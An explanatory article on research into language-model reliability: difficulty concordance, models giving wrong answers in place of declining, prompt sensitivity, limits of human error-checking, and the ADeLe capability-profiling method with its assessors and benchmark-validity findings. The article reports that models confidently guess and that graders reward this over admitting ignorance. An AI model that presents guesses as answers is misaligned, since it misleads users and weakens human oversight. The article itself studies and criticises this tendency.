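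Every model did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, and the correlation was high in nearly every case, except for BLOOM on addition. But no model family had a range of easy questions that its models always got right. No LLaMA model reached 60% at the lowest level of difficulty, after a correction for lucky guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. It came closest to an error-free range on science questions, where its results were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

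Zhou and colleagues suspect that models still get easy items wrong because developers aimed for higher benchmark scores, which a model can achieve without getting all the easy items right. Larger training sets also tend to contain more difficult material.

They summarised the pattern with difficulty concordance, the 2021 measure of generality applied to human difficulty. Shaped-up models were less concordant than raw ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that they did worse on easy items, because a model can improve at every difficulty and still become much less concordant. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and an early model solves half the items below 1 and nothing else. By the 2021 formula, its spread ($S$) is 0.5 and its generality ($1/S$) is 2. A later model that solves 90% of the items at every level has a spread of 3 and a generality of 0.33.

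The measure does capture a problem for users. They soon learn not to bother with the early model, but they can't tell which tenth of the later model's answers to distrust.

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Most benchmarks treat a refusal and a wrong answer as the same failure. Zhou and colleagues separated them, and measured how readily a model guesses by

$$\frac{i}{a+i}$$

where $i$ is the share of incorrect responses and $a$ the share of avoidant ones. This is the proportion of non-correct responses that are wrong answers. They call a tendency towards high values ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge.

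Suppose a hypothetical model gets 50% of items right, avoids 30% and gets 20% wrong. The ratio of wrong answers to all items not answered correctly is 20/50, or 40%. If its successor gets more items right (70%) but also more wrong (27%), and avoids only 3%, the ratio rises to 27/30, or 90%.

In the GPT family, avoidance fell steeply between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, a shaped-up model of 2022, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family. Raw models, which had no shaping, also gave considerably more wrong answers as their training compute grew.

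With a few weak exceptions, models were not more likely to decline harder questions, so users could not count on them to decline even the very hard ones.

When the early raw models avoided a question, they mostly produced text that did not answer it at all. Desmarais (2024), in *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*, a report for Euronews, instead described them as responding that they could not find an answer or needed more information. When shaped-up models avoided a question, they were more likely to respond that they did not know. Zhou and colleagues count this as progress, though it was inconsistent and far too small to offset the general drop in avoidance. So the older models were no better at recognizing their own limits, but their irrelevant text had accidentally protected users, who could easily see that it was not an answer.

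Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *SCIRIGOR*, used the paper's summary data to test AI agents that analyse scientific results. Giving each family equal weight, they found the same contrast between raw and shaped-up models, but noted that the summary data cannot show that shaping caused it. The nine matched pairs are better evidence about the effect of shaping, since the two models in each pair share their original training.

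### Changing the wording

Zhou and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording by calculating how likely a response is to stay in the same category when the prompt changes. For example, if a model solves an item with 12 of the 15 wordings, a user who gets the right answer once has an 80% chance of getting it again with a wording picked at random from the 15.

Raw GPT models and all the LLaMA models were very sensitive to prompt wording, even on addition, where the task is hardly ambiguous. GPT-3 davinci could solve some easy items only with carefully chosen prompts. The shaped-up models were generally more stable, most clearly in the GPT family, but at all levels of difficulty some of their results still varied with the wording. Some prompts also worked unusually well on hard items and worse on easy ones. Choosing a prompt because it worked on a hard item could therefore make errors on easy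 ones more likely.

### Can people catch the mistakes?

In the second human study, participants typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as right, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. They rarely missed errors in easy additions or in a fairly wide range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Other questions had almost no level of difficulty at which the models seldom erred and people reliably noticed the errors. Participants could tell that a question was hard, but this did not make them suspicious enough of the answer.

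"Humans are not able to supervise these models," Hernández-Orallo told *Nature*'s news service. This claim is stronger than the figures support, since participants did not accept most of the wrong answers, and specialists checking work in their own field might do better. The paper makes the narrower claim that relying on human oversight is a hazard, especially where the truth is critical. That warning would be justified even if people missed only one wrong answer in ten. In IBM's *Large(r) language models*, company inventor Bishwaranjan Bhattacharjee proposed asking whether a user can check a model's answers quickly, instead of whether bigger models are better. The results for anagrams and additions support this advice.

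Mark Steyvers and other scientists at UC Irvine (2025) also found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, and that answers worded to show uncertainty help them judge that accuracy better. Greater accuracy could even make supervision worse. As Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out, people may stop checking facts altogether if AI is right often enough.

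Zhou and colleagues thought that failures on simple questions would especially damage users' trust, but an experiment with 577 people gives some reason to doubt this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues had an AI system draw diagrams and made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the system less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

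### Less reliable or less predictable?

The larger, shaped-up models in the *Nature* paper were less sensitive to changes in wording and got more questions right, with GPT-4 outscoring GPT-3. The paper's title, which is easy to misread, calls such models "less reliable" because a question's difficulty was a poorer guide to whether they would fail, and because when they failed, they more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead of not answering.

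Whether the increase in wrong answers outweighs the gain in correct ones depends on how much harm a mistake does. The invented model from earlier got 50% right and 20% wrong, and its successor got 70% right and 27% wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point, an avoidant response earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $k$ points, then over 100 questions the older model scores $50-20k$ and the newer one $70-27k$. The newer model scores higher unless a wrong answer does nearly three times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is unlikely in a quiz but possible in a hospital pharmacy.

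Four outside scientists gave their views in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Teodoro Calonge, of the University of Valladolid, said the conclusions confirmed his suspicions. Josep Curto, of the Open University of Catalonia, called the paper rigorous but noted that the human participants were not experts. His colleague Andreas Kaltenbrunner doubted that many people use language models to solve anagrams, add numbers or locate cities, tasks that are particularly hard for the models.

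Kaltenbrunner's main reservation was that the paper did not test o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had released it two weeks before the paper came out. Pablo Haya Coll, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, tried the paper's example prompts on an early version, o1-preview, and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. He complained that *Nature* had taken more than a year to publish the paper. Zhou and colleagues listed the lack of reasoning models, and of models that use outside tools, as a limitation. This limitation is serious because a model that can use a calculator should be able to add 3913 and 92 correctly.

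### Easy questions since 2024

Zhou and colleagues also published a collection of examples from newer models, including o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but for "myyum" it answered "mummy" instead of "yummy". The smaller o1-mini spent 103 seconds on one problem and got it wrong, when it could have declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a very hard question about cities but failed a much simpler one whose answer was Munich.

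The examples prove that these models could still make such mistakes, but not that they made them often. Zhou and colleagues took their examples of models failing to decline to answer only from the hardest 1% of items. Haya Coll's trial was just as informal, and its results are compatible with theirs, because o1-preview may have failed far fewer easy items than GPT-4 but still failed some.

More systematic work found the same weakness in other models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that leading models could solve graduate-level problems but still failed some elementary ones, and that scaling did not seem to be closing the gap. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested three models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on families of grade-school maths problems and found that the models failed systematically on some of them. Systematic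 failures are predictable in principle, so assessors, which are separate models that forecast whether a system will succeed on a given item, might be able to anticipate them. Kim and colleagues also point out that a score of 99.9% still means 1,000 failures in every million queries.

The evidence on sensitivity to prompt wording is mixed. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini had a stability of at least 0.96, on a scale up to 1, when changes to the prompt didn't affect its meaning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had at least 0.91. Both were much less stable on questions at the edge of their knowledge. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 69.2% on one kind of instruction, but a reliability of only 12.0% once the test took small variations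 into account. These results show that the problem persisted after GPT-4, but not how common it is now, because all three models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

### Getting models to decline

Zhou and colleagues proposed that developers collect much more data on which questions people find hard and which wrong answers they fail to notice, then penalise models in training for errors on easy questions and for errors that people miss. For medicine and other critical fields, they suggested giving models an explicit option to decline, or pairing them with a second AI system that checks their answers. They did not want models to refuse as often as possible. In Hernández-Orallo's summary, models should get better at easy questions and decline the hard ones, so that people know where they can use the models.

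Yael Moros-Daval, a co-author, later described a way to make models decline questions they may get wrong. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) proposes estimating a model's confidence in each answer and replacing the answer with "I don't know" when confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80%. She also considers the difficulty of the question, because a model that declines easy questions is much less useful than one that declines hard questions equally often. The approach needs trustworthy confidence estimates, and Zhou and colleagues warn that training on human feedback can make a model's own estimates unreliable.

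The usual way of grading also gives developers a reason not to train models to admit ignorance, because it rewards guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess made with 20% confidence earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. They suggested stating a confidence threshold in the instructions and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match it. With a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer loses 4 points. A guess made with 20% confidence then loses 3 points on average, and guessing improves the expected score only when confidence is above 80%.

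*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models and found that guessing was still very common. The models answered 98.3% of clearly worded factual questions, getting 59.9% of all the questions right and 38.5% wrong, so the ratio $i/(a+i)$ was about 96%. When the researchers removed the detail that identified who or what a question was about, the models asked for clarification 33.7% of the time and the ratio fell to about 51%. The models could therefore hold back when a question was visibly incomplete, but they hardly ever did so when they didn't know the answer.

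A model can know a lot and still have a high ratio, since one that gets 95% of questions right and guesses at the rest scores 100%. Zhou and colleagues also doubted that guessing has to come with scale or shaping. They noted that developers had usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain, and that training with other aims might have different results.

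## Can benchmark results show what an AI system is capable of?

Governments and companies can rarely run evaluations as large as the 2024 *Nature* study, so they rely on benchmark scores that others have published. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues have studied where these scores come from and what people can infer from them about capability.

### Who sets the records

A benchmark record depends partly on which researchers tried to set it. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, analysed 25 benchmarks and about 2,000 results from Papers With Code, a website that collected machine-learning papers and their scores. They traced each result to its paper and grouped the researchers and institutions into communities, using links beyond co-authorship. Communities were more likely to set records if they mixed companies with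 universities, spanned several institutions and kept trying.

A run of records on a benchmark may therefore reflect the interest of a persistent and well-connected group rather than a new AI capability. The study can't show that persistence causes records, since groups with promising results have more reason to persist. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warn against extending the finding beyond the popular benchmarks they chose.

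Many benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered data on 1,688 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. A large fraction quickly approached saturation, the point where scores are so high that they no longer separate systems. Many others were never widely used, and progress often came in unforeseen bursts.

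### The AI Collaboratory

In December 2018 the European Commission launched AI Watch, a service to monitor the development and impact of AI in Europe. Its Joint Research Centre worked with Hernández-Orallo on a database called the AI Collaboratory. Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez (2020), in *AI Watch*, explained that the Commission needed such a database because policymakers could not tell whether a new result was a narrow improvement or a sign of a more general ability.

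The same three authors described the design in *Tracking AI*. Each result in the database has a "who" (the AI system), a "what" (the task) and a "how" (the testing conditions). Users can group systems into families or technologies, and tasks into clusters and eventually into abilities. If several systems of one type did well on many tasks that needed the same ability, that would be better evidence of the ability than any single score. The data came from existing collections such as Papers With Code and OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning experiments.

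The authors expected two main difficulties. Tasks can be sorted into abilities in many ways, with no single correct one. Projects like this also tend to lose funding or popularity and stop, although the authors thought the Commission's backing would protect theirs. Hernández-Orallo's later project, ADeLe, has a similar aim. It took a list of abilities from the European collaboration but keeps its data on a separate platform.

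In 2019, Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold drew on research on humans, other animals and AI to list 14 abilities, including auditory processing, comprehension and expression, and quantitative and logical reasoning. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021), Tolan and colleagues wrote a rubric for each ability and used the rubrics to mark which abilities various work tasks and AI benchmarks required. This let them connect benchmarks with jobs, because a benchmark may require some of the same abilities as an accountant's work even if it includes none of the same tasks.

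However, the rubrics recorded only whether a task needed an ability, not how much of it. Simple addition and a research-level proof both need quantitative reasoning, so a yes-or-no rating can't explain why a system succeeds at one and fails at the other.

### From averages to predictions

Published benchmark results are usually averages, which can hide where a system fails. Suppose two medical chatbots both get 90% of questions right. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other gets every question about children wrong. A hospital could use the second for adults, but it couldn't tell this from the average. Burnell and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023) that evaluators should break results down by the features of the test items and publish the result on every item. Other researchers could then look for patterns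 that the original evaluators had missed.

*Predictable artificial intelligence*, which Hernández-Orallo wrote with Lexin Zhou and others, argues that predictability should take priority over performance, because trust, control and safety all depend on people being able to anticipate what a system will do. A fairly weak system can be safe if its users know where it works and use it only there. Predictability does not guarantee safety, since a system can be predictably harmful, but without it users cannot know which tasks the system should not be given.

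An assessor learns from a system's past results and can forecast whether the system will succeed on a new item before it runs. In *Reject before you run* (2022), Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and others used small assessors to predict the results of much larger language models, so that an operator could reject questions that the large model would probably get wrong. However, assessors that work from the text of a question are hard to interpret and usually do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question.

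### Rating what each item requires

ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, combines these ideas. Zhou and colleagues released it as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They ask how much of a capability an item needs, on a scale from 0 to "5+", rather than whether the item needs it at all.

They wrote 18 rubrics, with three example items for each level. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, with levels running roughly from primary school to graduate school. The last two cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need to finish it, both of which can make an item harder without requiring more skill. For instance, ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get right than one addition, but they need no more mathematical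 ability.

The battery contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Rating them all by hand on 18 scales was impractical, so OpenAI's GPT-4o did it. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good, though a check by people who had not helped develop the rubrics would have been stricter.

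Zhou and colleagues measure a system's level in an ability such as logical reasoning by taking the items at each level of logical demand, leaving out any that demand more of another ability. They fit an S-shaped curve to the system's success rates and define its ability as the level at which it would succeed half the time. This is essentially the area under the agent characteristic curve, which Hernández-Orallo had used to measure capability in 2021.

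On knowledge of natural sciences, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and got 62% of the selected items right. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 item would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change its ability either.

The preprint by Zhou and colleagues gives a simple example of how to use a profile. A system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and faces an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0.

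| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The system will probably fail, because its second ability is two levels too low. Comparing the averages would lead to the opposite prediction, since the system's mean ability is 2.25 and the mean demand is 1.25. Judging by the profile, raising the second ability to 4 would give the system about an even chance, while raising the third would make no difference.

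A language model can apply ADeLe's rubrics to any written question, so ADeLe doesn't need an expert for each domain, unlike the measurement layouts that Burden and colleagues used on the Animal-AI agents.

### What the benchmarks measure

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its designers say it tests. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions. The items should have an average demand of at least 2 on each capability the designers claim to measure, with a standard deviation of at least 1 so that they cover a range of levels. Their average demand on every other capability should be below 2.

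None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, was designed to test medical calculation, but its items were demanding and varied enough on only one capability, attention and scanning, which here means finding the relevant details in a patient's notes. The ADeLe Team later calculated a validity percentage for each of the 14 benchmarks that were sensitive to at least one capability. This is the number of capabilities both claimed and measured, divided by the number either claimed or measured. SciBench, a set of science problems, scored highest at 40%, and nine benchmarks scored 0%.

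A validity of 0% means that a test's results can't show how much of the capability in its name a system has, but the test can still be relevant to that capability. For example, a test made up entirely of very hard logic problems would fail the first condition because its items would all have similar demands, but nobody could pass it without logic.

Tests that are all described as measuring mathematical reasoning can differ greatly in difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems. The model's quantitative reasoning level was 4.5, while a typical GSM8K item needs a level of about 2 and an OlymMATH Hard item may need 4 or 5. Someone who saw only one of the two scores could conclude that the model reasons very well or hardly at all.

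### Predicting success on new items

Zhou and colleagues tested how well the demand levels predict success by training an assessor for each of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Each assessor receives an item's 18 demand levels and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. The researchers compared this approach with two assessors that use the question's text. One was a fine-tuned version of the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the other used a simpler numerical summary of the words.

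Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that an assessor gives a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. Predicting success from the model's average score alone also scores 0.5, because every item gets the same chance.

The demand-based assessor averaged 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, about the same as fine-tuned LLaMA. It scored 0.81 on tasks the assessors had not seen in training, compared with 0.79 for LLaMA and 0.74 for the word summary. Its score fell to 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks, and the other two scores fell much further.

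The advantage over LLaMA on new tasks is small, but the demand-based assessor has others. On familiar tasks its stated probabilities were off by about one percentage point on average, compared with four for LLaMA. It also took about 4 seconds per model to train and test on a laptop processor, while LLaMA needed around 300 hours on a graphics processor. (Rating the items takes longer, but only has to happen once.)

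Microsoft's summary for a general audience, *ADeLe*, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which is not an accuracy and comes from familiar tasks. The ADeLe Team reports an AUROC of 0.851 for GPT-4o on new tasks.

The result on new benchmarks is probably the most relevant to deployment, since users keep asking new kinds of questions. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given a random success and a random failure, the assessor ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. That is much better than an average score, but not good enough to rely on alone where a mistake could kill someone. Performance on real questions may also be harder to predict, because Zhou and colleagues removed ambiguous items and those on which their two AI graders disagreed.

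The assessors are trained directly on the demand levels and each model's record of successes and failures, not on the ability profiles. Their accuracy is therefore good evidence that the demand levels capture something about difficulty, but only indirect evidence that a model's 18 ability levels are right.

### Why these 18 scales?

Many researchers would rather discover capabilities from data than choose them in advance. They use factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same systems tend to do well. The ADeLe Team objects that this method misses any capability that all current models have or that none has. Results have also been inconsistent. One study of language models found three underlying factors, another found one, and a similar analysis by the research group Epoch AI found two.

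Choosing the scales in advance avoids this problem, but researchers then need another reason to trust them. Zhou and colleagues argue that their scales predict well, and report that none of the alternative taxonomies they tried came close. But the ADeLe Team's later article says the initial choice of taxonomy matters less as long as researchers build predictive models to test it and select the important dimensions. If that is right, good predictions don't show that these 18 capabilities are the real ones.

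Zhou and colleagues wanted level 4 to mean the same on every scale, so they adopted a rule of thumb that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve an item of level $l$, which is one in a thousand at level 4. But their example of an item that may be level 4 in modelling other minds is the Sally–Anne task. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds can answer correctly. Comparisons between a model's social and mathematical levels are therefore doubtful until someone calibrates the scales.

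In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero and colleagues define an item's level as $-\log_B p$, where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would solve it and $B$ is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, an item that one person in a thousand could solve is at level 3. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to adjust results from the groups that researchers have tested. Their scale again ties difficulty to a human population, as the 2024 *Nature* study did.

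### Beyond level 5

ADeLe's first version has no separate levels above 5 and few good items at the top of the scale. Strong models succeed on many of these top items, so their ability scores are extrapolated above 5. These scores depend heavily on how the curves are fitted. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumption half the total weight. A score of 6 or 7 is therefore partly a guess about how a model would do on harder items that have not been written.

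The battery also contains only text, and the models had no tools, so the results can't show whether an agent will finish a week-long software project or how a robot will perform in a kitchen. Capabilities also don't show what a system will tend to do with them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe in a proposal to measure these tendencies, or propensities, as well.

Another weakness is that the method estimates each ability almost in isolation. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a system at level 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and level 1 in natural sciences. The system fails an item that requires level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, because it doesn't know enough natural science. The method counts this as a failure in formal sciences, where the item's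 demand is highest, and ignores it when estimating the system's level in natural sciences. The more uneven a system is, the more this can distort its profile, although showing unevenness is one of a profile's main purposes.

The same analysis used ADeLe to follow progress over time. The Policy Lab took the profiles of 21 language models, combined the 18 dimensions into ten groups, and fitted a straight line to the models that set or equalled a record in each group. The lines fitted well except perhaps in attention and scanning, and all of them ended above level 5. The Policy Lab also compared the models with 13- and 14-year-olds around the world, using data on the students' answers to 183 school test questions. Wherever it could make the comparison, models had overtaken a student at about the 80th percentile by mid-2024.

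A straight line means something different on each scale. On the scale for how long a task would take a person, each level is roughly ten times longer than the last, so a straight line means exponential growth in task length. This agrees with the trend found by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The other scales have no natural unit like time, so a straight line on them could partly reflect the spacing chosen for the levels.

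The Policy Lab found no sign of a plateau, but its method would make one hard to see. It draws a line through record-holders, so the line can't slope downwards, and a period without new records adds no points. The data also leave out Anthropic's Claude models, and the highest scores depend on extrapolation. The Policy Lab treats the results as only mild evidence that AI will keep improving across the board. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version of ADeLe, and has asked other researchers to help extend it.
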